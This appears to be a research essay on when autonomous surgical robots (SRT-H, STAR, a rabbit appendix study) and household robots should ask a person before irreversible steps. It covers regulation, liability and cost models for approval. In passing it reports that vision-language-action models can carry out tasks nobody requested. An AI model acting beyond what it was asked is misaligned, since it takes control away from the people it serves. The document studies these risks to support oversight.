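Approval before each cut would be unusually easy to add here, because the robot already has to stop. With three clips and a cut on each tube, a person has to reload or change the tool seven times between the first clip and the last cut. If the robot finishes one tube before the other, someone fits the cutter just before each of the two cuts. A designer could require the surgeon to confirm the target during that pause, which would add two questions per operation. That is far fewer than the roughly 130 approvals in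 the cuff study, so the surgeon would be less likely to answer out of habit.

Asking before the first clip on each tube would be even better, because a mistake would not yet have closed anything off. The question should be about the anatomy, as in the critical view of safety, rather than just a request for permission.

The strongest defence of Kim and colleagues is that they were working on dead tissue, where a wrong cut would only ruin a gallbladder from a butcher. They wanted to find out how far the robot could get by itself, so any question to the surgeon would have counted against it. The group could add approvals when SRT-H moves to living animals, as it did with STAR, but the perfect score on eight gallbladders does not justify leaving them out.

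### A learned policy with gates before the cut

The team that removed the appendix from live rabbits in 2026 put explicit barriers in front of its irreversible step. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, a neural network could request the electric current that divides the tissue, but the current flowed only if five conditions were met:

- The network's request was above a set threshold.
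- It made the request twice in a row.
- The jaw of the cutting instrument was closed.
- The system was armed.
- An operator interlock allowed it.

These conditions protect against different errors. Requiring two requests in a row filters out a momentary glitch but not a lasting mistake about the anatomy, because the requests are only a fifth of a second apart. Requiring a closed jaw prevents the robot from applying current with an open instrument, though the jaw may be closed on the wrong tissue. Only the operator's part adds a judgement from outside the software. In the three operations the robot completed, it applied current for 10.8 seconds in total, and the jaw was closed at every recorded moment.

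The team was also stricter about false alarms than about missed cuts. Before using the policy on animals, it required the network to request current wrongly in no more than 5% of cases on unseen recordings and to miss no more than 30% of the correct moments. This makes sense because a surgeon can repeat a missed cut but can't reverse a wrong one. The network requested current wrongly in 1.9% of cases and missed 3.2% of the correct moments.

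The rabbit study also suggests that a network like SRT-H's high-level policy could perform poorly in a new setting. The team had trained a similar component to recognise the phase of the operation from video: approaching to grip, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. On a rabbit cadaver, the component jumped ahead to cutting within a median of 10.6 seconds and stayed there, because its output could only move forward. In the live animals, it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the robot's control steps, about as often as a random choice among the four phases would. The surgeon therefore set the phase by pressing a key.

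SRT-H's much higher figure of 97% comes from tests on the same kind of tissue, in the same kind of laboratory, that the team used to train it. The rabbit team blames its failure on a change in the camera images, and breathing, bleeding and smoke would cause a similar change if SRT-H operated on a living pig. Without step approval, nothing would stop the robot if its high-level policy then moved on to cutting too early.

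Software that is more accurate on recordings can even be less safe. The rabbit team used a simulator to compare versions of its software in which more or less of the image-processing network had been retrained. With more retraining, the average error in predicted movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

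### From butchers' tissue to living animals

Krieger is fairly cautious about moving to patients. He told Science Friday that if the robot proves safe and effective in live pigs, the team can design a first human study and seek regulatory approval. He expected robots to perform simpler functions, such as suction and holding tissue, within a few years, but said procedures like gallbladder removal would take "a while". A surgeon would always supervise. He wants to automate because the workload per surgeon is rising, and a tired surgeon could watch the robot do part of an operation. This conflicts somewhat with relying on the surgeon to stop the robot, because a tired surgeon is also worse at spotting errors.

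As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of SRT-H in a live pig or a person. SRT-H learned entirely from tissue outside the body, and the rabbit results suggest that moving to live subjects may require a large amount of new data. The rabbit team trained its policy on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, and found that first training it on 533 demonstrations from cadavers made no difference to whether it passed the tests for use on animals. The instruments and sensors also differed between the two sets, so something other than dead tissue may explain why the cadaver data didn't help.

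Other learned systems have worked in living animals, mostly on steps that are easier to reverse. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced that a robot had held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. Its developers had trained the control policy by trial and error in a simulator and transferred it to the robot without retraining. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports that a system managed the surgeon's view throughout soft-tissue operations in vivo, with better views and a lower reported workload than with a human assistant. Changes to the view are easy to reverse, so there is little reason to approve each movement.

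Headlines are a poor guide to how autonomous such robots are. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig without any human* (2026) describes an operation without human assistance, but SRT-H received similar descriptions even though people loaded its clips. A humanoid robot took part in a gallbladder removal in 2026. According to UC San Diego, surgeons teleoperated it and had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery.

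### Later systems, and who chooses the task

Members of the SRT-H group moved on to stitching with a learned policy. *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets up a standard test in which a da Vinci research robot has to pick up a needle, pass it through tissue and tie a knot. The paper describes SRT-H's gallbladder tasks as "notably less-dexterous" than suturing, and complete autonomous suturing as unsolved.

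Their main improvement was giving the policy a target point for the needle, which made insertion 59% to 74% more accurate than the task instruction alone. They added the point for precision, but it would also suit step approval, because a surgeon could accept or move the mark on the image before the needle went in. SRT-H's instruction to cut the left tube gives the surgeon much less to check.

Several groups are trying to reduce the need for recorded robot movements, which are expensive to collect. *Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the next camera images together with the robot's next movements. It learns first from surgical video with no movement records, then from a smaller set of full demonstrations. Across four simulated tasks, such as moving a block from one peg to another, this raised the average success rate from 63.5% to 77.8%. The model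 still failed more than one attempt in five, and the tasks were much simpler than dividing a duct.

A robot that predicts images could in principle show the surgeon what it expects to happen before it cuts, but Bao and colleagues use the predictions only to control the robot. A surgeon would also have to remember that the same model produces both the picture and the movement, so if it has misidentified the duct, it may still produce a convincing picture of a clean cut.

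*SurgVIL* (2026) goes further and learns from openly available surgical videos. The rabbit team reports that this method and a similar earlier one locate the instruments with an error of 6 to 12 mm. In the team's own simulator, leaving sensor delays uncorrected caused depth errors of about 2.7 mm and cut successful lifts from 81% to 19%. Public video is plentiful, but it may not yet be safe to train on for a step that needs millimetre accuracy.

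Some designs leave more room for a surgeon's check. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), a system for removing damaged tissue, divides a single expert demonstration into skills and gives each one explicit conditions that must hold before and after it. A designer could add a surgeon's confirmation to the conditions for a cut, whereas in SRT-H the change from clipping to cutting happens inside a neural network. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), the robot only pulls the thread through as the surgeon sews, so the surgeon still decides on each puncture.

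Wang and colleagues propose an endoscopic "copilot" that has two levels, like SRT-H, but the surgeon chooses the task, such as pulling back a flap of tissue with the forceps. One model uses the video to determine the direction for each instrument, and a second converts this into movement. They say such systems can't yet carry out a whole operation continuously, and they want the system to display its reasoning when its confidence is low or the surgeon asks. But a model that reasons at length may be too slow to keep up with moving tissue.

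Letting the surgeon choose the task would stop a robot from starting to cut too early, the failure that the rabbit team's phase predictor would have caused. It would not by itself stop the robot from cutting in the wrong place, because a surgeon who approves dividing the cystic duct still relies on the robot to find it.

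## How regulators treat a robot that needs a surgeon's approval

SRT-H and the robot that operated on rabbits are research systems, and no regulator has had to decide whether they may operate on patients. FDA, the US regulator, has allowed companies to sell a few robots that do part of an operation themselves. In each case, it relied on the surgeon deciding what the robot would do.

### What FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023

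Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from FDA databases and found 49 surgical robots. They graded each robot's autonomy on their own scale and checked whether clinical data accompanied the robot.

| Level | Robots | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – |
| Total | 49 | 19 |

Thirty of the 49 robots had no clinical data. This is easier to defend for a teleoperated robot that resembles an older one than for a machine that cuts by itself. Six of the seven robots above Level 1 did have clinical data. These counts do not measure the size or quality of the clinical studies.

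The three Level 3 robots are the bone mill TSolution One, the hair-harvesting ARTAS and the prostate biopsy robot Mona Lisa. Mona Lisa's software proposes where to take samples, and the doctor can change the plan. The robot then positions a needle guide and a stopper that limits the needle's depth. The FDA first cleared all three robots in 2015 or earlier. Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but their evidence for it after 2015 is three new Level 2 robots.

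The absence of Level 4 robots is also slightly less informative because the team didn't search the database for FDA's strictest route to market, which a Level 4 robot would probably have to take. They searched the databases for the two lighter routes and a general register of devices. The register should have included such a robot, so they are unlikely to have missed one.

According to Lee and colleagues, the Level 2 and 3 robots limit risk by having the surgeon review and decide which automated actions or strategies the machine carries out. They think this may be adequate for current robots but not for more autonomous ones. The randomised ROBODOC trial suggests that the surgeon's review can be inadequate even at Level 3, because surgeons in the trial approved a plan that left out a tendon.

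Clearances since 2023 have not obviously changed this pattern. The semi-autonomous version of Monogram's knee robot received clearance in March 2025, according to Zimmer Biomet (2025). MedTech Dive reports that Medtronic's Hugo, a rival to da Vinci, received clearance that December. MassRobotics' *Revolve Surgical wins FDA clearance for surgical robot* describes a newer abdominal robot that still works under the surgeon's direct control. MedDeviceGuide's industry guide *Robotic Surgery Devices* lists no cleared robot at Level 4 or 5.

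### A name that implies no autonomy

The FDA avoids the term "surgical robot" and has preferred "robotically-assisted surgical device" since its discussion paper for a public workshop, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015). The agency explains on its web page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a device "is not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". Lee and colleagues interpret the FDA's term as a claim that no cleared system has any autonomy, which leaves the surgeon entirely responsible for safety.

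The description fits da Vinci, but not TSolution One, which mills bone while the surgeon watches. FDA could argue that a bone mill falls outside its term, which covers only instruments that a surgeon moves through small incisions. That argument doesn't exclude Maestro, a Moon Surgical robot that holds the camera in keyhole surgery. Heather Agler, deputy director of the FDA office for surgical devices, used Maestro as an example in an August 2026 talk. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026) said its software recognises the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera "autonomously" to keep a chosen one in view. She also placed autonomous tasks in robotic surgery on a spectrum between full human control and full autonomy.

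One official's talk describes the machines better than the web page does, though it is not agency policy. The term also doesn't distinguish a robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements from one that carries out an approved plan while the surgeon has only a stop button, and this difference is what a hospital most needs to know about approval.

### Three routes to market

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how much a manufacturer has to prove.

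| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer has to show | Robots in Lee's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, the "predicate", is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate | 44 |
| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate, but there is no predicate | Controls written for this type of device keep the risk acceptable | 5 |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The risk is high (Class III) | The device is safe and effective | 0 |

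Lee and colleagues report that the FDA puts every surgical robot in Class II, the category for moderate-risk devices. The precedent dates from 1993, when the FDA cleared AESOP, a robot that positions the camera. The FDA has since put robots that remove bone or prostate tissue in the same class, though their mistakes are much harder to reverse.

THINK Surgical's hand-held knee robot, TMINI, is an example of the 510(k) route. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency received an application for TMINI on 2 January 2026 and found the robot substantially equivalent on 3 March. The record classes TMINI as an "orthopedic stereotaxic instrument" under a neurology regulation. A stereotaxic instrument guides a tool to a point with known coordinates, which is part of what the robot does. But the category comes from an older kind of device and does not indicate how much the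 robot does by itself.

Agler warned manufacturers that adding autonomy can change a device's classification, so a Class II device may then need premarket approval. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots will fall into Class III. They expect that classification to increase confidence in the robots' safety but also to require more time and money, which could shut out small companies and specialties with small markets.

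A manufacturer therefore has a commercial reason to keep the surgeon's approval in the design. This is good for patients if the surgeon can catch mistakes, but the paperwork would look much the same if surgeons pressed the approval button without checking carefully.

### When each robot is compared with the last one

Under the 510(k) route, each new device can differ a little from the one before until a much more complex machine reaches the market. Lee and colleagues call this cycle "predicate creep".

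Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot that needs the surgeon's approval before every clip and cut. Its second model needs approval once per duct or artery, and its third needs it only once, at the start. FDA might find each new model substantially equivalent to the one before, without anyone having to compare the third with the first, even though the third has replaced step approval with plan approval. FDA can ask for more evidence when a change raises new safety questions, but the reviewer has to recognise that requiring fewer approvals is such a change.

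A new type of device can have a successor soon after it is authorized. Law (2025), in *FDA clears CMR Surgical's Versius Plus robot*, reports that FDA authorized the first Versius through the De Novo pathway in October 2024 and cleared Versius Plus, for removing gallbladders, 14 months later. There is no sign that the newer model is more autonomous.

FDA and a patient-safety group also disagree about how much evidence a new use of an existing robot needs. In December 2025 FDA cleared da Vinci SP for breast removal that leaves the nipple in place. The group has asked the agency to withdraw that use until long-term cancer data exist, according to Congress.wiki's *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026). FDA says it based earlier clearances for operations common in cancer patients, such as prostate removal, on 30 days of follow-up, which is long enough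 to detect a leaking bowel but too short to show whether a cancer returns.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make agreed types of software update without a new application each time. Surgical Robotics Technology reports that FDA has cleared one for ScoPilot, the software that moves Maestro's camera. Such a plan suits a camera, but for a robot that cuts, it should rule out any update that removes or weakens an approval step, because FDA would have relied on that step when it judged the risk.

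Guidance on these problems is some way off. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists documents on robotically-assisted surgical devices and on choosing a predicate device, but only as "under construction", below two lists of higher-priority topics.

### Newer proposals that count the harm as well

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA paper grades risk by how strongly the software directs the user towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. The levels of surgical autonomy do not take those consequences into account.

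According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also asks whether some AI systems need extra oversight because they act over several steps by themselves and leave fewer chances for human review. That description could easily fit SRT-H, though it is unclear whether FDA would count a surgical robot's neural network as generative AI. FDA's paper is not binding, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026).

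US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from FDA regulation, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Agler gives time-critical advice as an example that fails this test. Software that processes medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption either, and that would include a program that judges the critical view of safety. If regulators doubt that a clinician can properly check urgent advice, they have at least as much reason to doubt that a surgeon can properly check a cut that is seconds away before approving it.

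Agler's list of risks includes this problem. A machine may carry out a mistaken action before the user can stop it, users may defer to a system that is wrong, and an operator with less to do may lose track of the patient's condition. Most of the remedies she lists are tests on the bench, in animals, in patients and with the people who will use the device. Testing with users, known as human factors testing, could determine whether an approval step works. A manufacturer could show surgeons a series of plans, some with a deliberate error, and report how many errors the surgeons caught and how long they took.

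A draft paper for the surgical society SAGES goes further than FDA and makes irreversibility part of the classification. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, argue that surgical software differs from diagnostic software because it guides permanent actions with no time to cross-check. They propose three tiers:

- Low risk covers planning and analysis tools that don't guide the operation directly. These would need basic safety and usability tests.
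- Moderate risk covers real-time guidance and semi-autonomous instruments that need human oversight. These would need clinical studies.
- High risk covers autonomous systems and anything that can start an irreversible action independently. These would need randomised trials, continued monitoring and automatic shutdown triggers.

This is a better basis for regulation than a level of autonomy alone, but the draft applies it inconsistently. Its high-risk examples include Versius and MIRA, though surgeons control both robots directly. If "independently" means without a surgeon's approval, a manufacturer could also move a cutting robot from high to moderate risk just by adding an approval button. The tier should depend on evidence that the surgeon pressing the button catches mistakes.

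### Would a Level 4 robot be practising medicine?

The FDA generally doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, so it doesn't supervise or accredit surgeons' training. It does expect manufacturers to provide adequate training for their robots. Hospitals and specialty boards decide who is competent to operate.

A robot that made its own surgical decisions would not fit this division of labour. Lee and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues in 2017, worry that Level 4 and 5 robots would count as practising medicine. They say medical societies, regulators and engineers would have to work out together how to evaluate these robots.

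The worry is weaker for Level 4 than for Level 5. On Lee's scale, the surgeon still has to accept a Level 4 robot's plan, so a doctor makes the final decision, at least formally. But if something unexpected forces the robot to depart from the plan, the surgeon hasn't approved what it does next.

FDA already regulates some autonomous products as devices, even though they choose and deliver treatment without a person's approval. Agler's examples include insulin pumps that adjust the dose and implants that correct an abnormal heart rhythm. But each repeatedly makes one narrow kind of decision from a few measurements. Choosing where to divide a duct in inflamed tissue is closer to what hospitals expect of a trained surgeon, whose competence is examined, so it would be odd not to examine the robot's competence too.

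### What European law requires of human oversight

In the European Union, a surgical robot must meet the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through warnings and training. The regulation does not require a surgeon to approve the robot's actions. An approval step fits most naturally among the protective measures, so a manufacturer should not use it to excuse a hazard that a better sensor could remove.

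Autonomy can also raise a device's class in Europe. The regulation puts treatment devices in the highest class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient, and gives closed-loop systems as an example. A robot that identified the cystic duct and cut it without a surgeon's approval might fall under this rule, though it is debatable whether identifying the duct counts as diagnosis.

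The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A learned policy such as SRT-H clearly meets this definition, but a mill that follows a stored path may not. The Act could therefore not cover an older robot that removes more tissue than SRT-H does.

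Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. Designers have to make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
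- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that brings it to a safe halt

None of these requires approval before each step, so a manufacturer could argue that a well-trained surgeon with a stop button is enough. That argument is weak for an irreversible cut, because a stop that comes too late is not effective oversight. The requirement that measures match the risk therefore supports approval before the cut, but a manufacturer and an assessor could reasonably read it differently.

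The same article of European law has a more specific rule for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, but no such rule for surgery. At least two people must generally confirm a match from one of these systems before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not yet apply to surgical robots. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028.

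### Who answers for harm after an approved step

Few courts have dealt with harm from AI in surgery, so most of the discussion applies older rules to new machines. A fuller treatment comes from a SAGES paper by four surgeons and researchers and a law scholar at Maastricht University. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, divide possible liability among three parties:

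- The surgeon is liable for negligence if they fall below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon, for example by following a recommendation that such a surgeon would have recognised as wrong.
- The developer can be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn about known limits.
- The hospital can be liable if it did not vet the system, maintain it or withdraw it when it performed badly.

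The surgeon's approval doesn't remove the developer's or the hospital's responsibility. If a robot's software mislabels a duct, the surgeon approves the cut and the patient is injured, all three could share the blame. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a bile duct injury that follows five successive failures, two by the developer, two by the hospital and the last by the surgeon. But developers can use contracts with hospitals to disclaim liability or pass on its cost, so each party's share of liability in a lawsuit may differ from its share of the fault.

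In practice, the surgeon is the most exposed to blame. Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool, and have held them liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. Surgeons largely accept that they are ultimately responsible. Refusing an AI's advice may not protect them either. In a survey of the public, clinicians who rejected its advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame when the patient did badly.

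There are good reasons to hold the surgeon who gives approval responsible. The surgeon knows the patient, has explained the risks and can refuse approval. If a company, a hospital and an operating team shared the responsibility, each might assume that another had checked. Surgeons who know they will be held responsible for a cut also have a reason to look closely before approving it. Surgeons are already responsible if they cut the wrong duct by hand, so the robot does not create this duty.

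The opposing argument is that approval can leave a surgeon responsible for a decision they had no real chance to make. BJS Academy, a surgical education site, points out that surgeons remain responsible for decisions based on opaque software, and that deferring to it is a particular risk when time is short. The developer chooses what the screen shows, how long the surgeon has to decide and how often the robot asks for approval. If STAR's operator had approved a bad stitch because a layer of bowel was hard to see, blaming the operator would do little to prevent another bad stitch, whereas the developer could add a sensor.

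The negligence standard can in principle account for this objection, because approving a step is not negligent if no reasonable surgeon would have spotted the error in the time available. But a judge or jury would decide with hindsight, as Way and colleagues did when they studied bile duct injuries.

Responsibility should therefore depend on the kind of approval. A surgeon who has ten minutes to edit a plan for a hip implant can fairly be held responsible for the position of the stem. It is less fair to hold a surgeon responsible for a puncture approved within a few seconds, and less fair still if the surgeon only had a stop button and did not press it in time. In those cases, more of the responsibility belongs to the developer, who decided that a few seconds were enough.

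This would be easier to apply if robots recorded what the surgeon saw at each approval, how long the question was on the screen and the software's confidence. The FDA's system for reporting problems is a poor substitute, because the agency warns that reports can be incomplete, duplicated or wrong, and that it is often hard to tell whether the device caused the harm.

Hashimoto and colleagues want hospitals to certify surgeons for each AI tool, with training in its known failures and in when to override it. They also suggest that a surgeon who isn't certified and doesn't tell the patient so could breach the duty to obtain informed consent. Certification would help with errors that a trained person can see, but it would make it easier to blame a certified surgeon for an error that nobody could have seen.

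Surgeons' organisations also need to describe the machines accurately for their advice to be useful. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026), a viewpoint published by the American College of Surgeons, states that robots have performed gallbladder removals autonomously. But SRT-H did only part of that operation, and only on pig tissue outside the body.

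An injured patient may also find that nobody is liable. The surgeon may have acted reasonably, the hospital may have maintained the robot properly, and the patient may be unable to prove that the software was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes claims against the manufacturer somewhat easier. It expressly treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a software defect doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The patient still has to show that the robot was defective, and the manufacturer will probably point out that a surgeon approved the step.

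## What the cases share, and what carries over to general-purpose robots

The surgical cases differ in what a person approves and in what causes the robot to request approval again. The table compares six robotic systems with the check surgeons make by hand before dividing the cystic duct.

| Case | What a person approves | When | On what information | What triggers a new request | Who or what can stop it | How far tested |
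|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon dividing the cystic duct by hand | That the three conditions of the critical view hold | Before the first clip | Live camera view | An unmet condition, which calls for more dissection | The surgeon | Routine use in patients |
| ROBODOC, milling bone | The implant's position, then the registration | Before milling | CT model and points probed on the bone | Bone movement, which pauses the robot | The surgeon; force and motion sensors | Patients, including a randomised trial |
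| AquaBeam, cutting prostate | A map of the tissue to remove | Before the jet starts | Ultrasound and a cystoscope view | A shift that the surgeon notices | The surgeon | Patients |
| STAR, joining bowel | The stitch plan and each firing of the needle | Before the first stitch, then before each needle | Proposed plan and a flat camera picture | A marker shift of more than 3 mm | The operator | Four live pigs |
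| STAR, closing the vaginal cuff (2021) | The position of doubtful stitches | When the robot's confidence is low | The planned stitch | Low confidence | The operator | 52 stitches in synthetic tissue |
| SRT-H, clipping and cutting | No individual step | – | Camera view and a running commentary | Nothing | The surgeon | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body |
| Learned policy removing the appendix | The start of each phase | Before each phase | Live camera view | The next phase | The surgeon; a joint limit | Four live rabbits |

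Of these robots, only the two that follow a plan approved beforehand have operated on patients. The clinical evidence is therefore about plan approval, which gives the surgeon the least control over each cut. Much less evidence supports approving single steps, and nearly all of it comes from animals and models.

The robots pause or request approval again when something moves, when confidence drops or when a phase ends. None of these triggers detects when a robot consistently mistakes one structure for another, and only the surgeon's manual check tests whether the target is right.

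### When a question is worth its cost

The threshold rule for a robot that asks when unsure assumed that the person always corrects the mistake. A more realistic rule needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the next step is wrong.
- q is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake.
- L is the loss if a wrong step goes ahead.
- c is the cost of asking, including any harm from the wait.

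If the robot doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the expected loss is c + p × (1 − q) × L, because some mistakes get past the reviewer. Asking is better when:

p × q × L > c

The pig operations supply rough numbers. Saeidi and colleagues report an average of 10.2 minutes of supervision in each of four operations, or 40.8 minutes for 86 stitches. That is about 28.5 seconds per stitch. In time alone, a question probably cost less than this, because the figure also covers repositioning the tool after bad stitches. Of the 86 stitches, 29 needed adjusting, so p is about 0.34. Nobody measured q, but suppose it was 0.9. Asking then pays if:

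L > 28.5 / (0.34 × 0.9) ≈ 93 seconds

The question is therefore worthwhile if a mistake would waste at least about a minute and a half. STAR took nearly three minutes per stitch in the pigs, so redoing a stitch would take long enough to justify asking, even if the extra punctures did no harm.

If a better robot misplaced one stitch in 100, the same calculation would give 28.5 / (0.01 × 0.9) seconds, or about 53 minutes. Redoing a stitch takes far less time than that, so the question is worth asking only if some bad stitches have serious consequences. If one misplaced stitch in 50 caused a leak, the leak would have to be as bad as 44 hours of lost time to justify the question. A leak can mean a second operation and a much higher risk of death, so the question would probably still be worth asking. It would not be worth asking for a stitch that a surgeon can easily inspect and repeat.

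The result depends just as much on q. This table gives the smallest loss that justifies a 28.5-second question:

| Chance that the step is wrong | Reviewer catches 90% of mistakes | Reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.6 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| 0.01 | 53 minutes | 2 hours 38 minutes |

The assumed 90% catch rate may be too high. In the pig surgeries, an operator approved every firing of the needle, yet 29 stitches still needed adjusting. If the operator had already approved most of those 29, the check before each firing caught far fewer than 90% of mistakes.

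When q is zero, no loss is large enough to justify asking. q is close to zero when the surgeon sees the same misleading view of the bile duct as the robot. A designer would then gain more by giving the surgeon better information, such as an X-ray of the ducts, than by having the robot ask more often.

### Asking at the last safe moment

STAR requested approval just before the needle went in, when the operator could still back away. A general-purpose robot in a home also takes irreversible steps, such as shredding a letter or washing a wool jumper at 90 degrees.

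A theoretical argument supports asking for confirmation late. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot designed to preserve people's power to reach their own goals. The robot sometimes asks for confirmation because a command may have been a mistake. When the action is irreversible, it has another reason to ask, because obeying would end the person's ability to change the decision and a delay preserves that ability for longer.

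The argument is sound but incomplete, because waiting can itself do harm, as when a surgical robot pauses with its jaw closed on bowel. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, states that a handover to a person needs a time limit, and that the robot needs a safe way to wait if the handover might outlast the safety margin. The surgical lesson therefore carries over with a small change. The robot should ask at the last moment when it can wait safely, which may come before the point of no return. A household robot, for example, should ask about a pan of hot oil before lifting it, even though the action only becomes irreversible when it pours.

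To do that, the robot has to identify which steps are irreversible. SRT-H's designers could have marked the two cuts among its 17 tasks in advance. In a home, whether a step is reversible often depends on the surroundings. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated robot arm that moves objects on a table. When the targets were close to the edge, robots that had to learn without anyone resetting the scene pushed more and more objects off the table and could not recover them. The researchers then added a soft shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table just as often, but none were permanently lost.

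A designer can therefore lower L by making the mistake recoverable instead of having the robot ask a question, an option surgeons rarely have. For example, a robot that clears out a wardrobe could put the clothes in a box for a month before anyone gives them away, so it wouldn't need approval for each shirt. Where such a change is easy to make, it is better than a question because it works even if the owner isn't paying attention.

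Approval before a step also requires a clear moment at which the robot decides to begin. Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that converts camera images and an instruction directly into movement. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) says that such models can carry out a task nobody requested, when they should stay still by default. It argues that for every input, the model should generate an explicit decision about whether to start, and that its movements should follow from that decision.

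A designer could add a person's approval much more easily by attaching it to that decision. But the same model would produce both the decision and the movement. If the model misidentified an object, it would probably still decide to start with full confidence, as with SRT-H's correction flag.

### Asking again when the scene has changed

STAR's 3 mm limit for suggesting a new plan comes from the width of its jaw, but a household robot has no single measurement that could set such a limit. It may need a new plan because a child has entered the kitchen, or because someone has put a full glass on a surface it was about to tip.

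*REMM* (Senthilkumaran, Wickramarachchi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general method. Its software keeps a permanent record of what the robot has observed, separate from the robot's current beliefs about the task, and links each belief to the facts that support it. For example, after putting a cup in a drawer, the robot might record that part of the task as complete. If the robot then notices that a person has taken the cup out, the software withdraws that conclusion and schedules a repair between skills, not in the middle of a movement.

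The approach was tested in 51 trials on physical robots. When people interfered with the scene, average task progress was 91%, compared with 57% for the best alternative. The gain is large, but some runs included help from an operator, so the figures don't describe the robot working alone.

The trials concerned the robot's beliefs, but a designer could treat a person's approval the same way, by linking it to the facts the person relied on. Permission to empty a bucket down the drain might depend on the bucket containing only water. If someone then added paint, the permission would lapse and the robot would have to ask again. This would suit a home better than a distance threshold, but it shares the main weakness of STAR's rule, because an approval lapses only if the robot detects the change.

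After a pause, a robot should also check its surroundings before it reuses a saved plan. Saved plans can help it resume, but *Physical AI* warns that restarting the software does not restore the physical scene. This check matters more for a robot that has waited two hours for its owner to answer than for one whose surgeon answers in seconds.

### Sensors that can take over a question

STAR's operator had to check whether both layers of bowel were in the jaw because the tool had no sensor for it. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested how far sensors can replace such questions in ordinary handling tasks. They simulated a robot arm that picks up an object and carries it to a target, and introduced failures themselves so that they knew the true cause of each. An object might slip from the gripper, for example, because the grip was too weak, the object too heavy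 or the surface too slippery.

They then trained simple classifiers to identify the cause from different sensors. With force data from the wrist and gripper, a classifier correctly identified the cause of a slip in 99% of cases. With camera images, no classifier was right in more than 55% of cases, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common cause. When the robot failed to find an object, a classifier using images identified the cause in 91% of cases.

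A robot that has dropped something should therefore usually check its force sensor before it interrupts anyone. A person watching the arm may learn no more than the camera images show, although Pathak and Krishna didn't test human observers. They acknowledge that they built part of the contrast between the force sensor and the camera into the simulation, because its images don't show grip force or friction, whereas a real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load.

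Pathak and Krishna also worked out when the robot should act, ask or consult a sensor. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If a is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

act: 11 − 10a

ask: 6 − 1.5a

Acting and asking have the same average loss at a ≈ 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the average loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. If it is right 80% of the time, it should act, which lowers the average loss from 4.8 to 3.0. This calculation improves on the simple rule above by allowing for a person whose answer makes things worse.

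Reading the sensor carries a penalty of only half a unit, but it helps only if the software can use the result. Pathak and Krishna gave the force data to six open vision-language models as ten lines of text. Four did better than always guessing the most common cause, but none scored above 0.55, compared with 0.99 for the simple classifier. The lesson about replacing approvals with sensors therefore carries over well to general-purpose robots, provided the developer tests the sensor and the software together.

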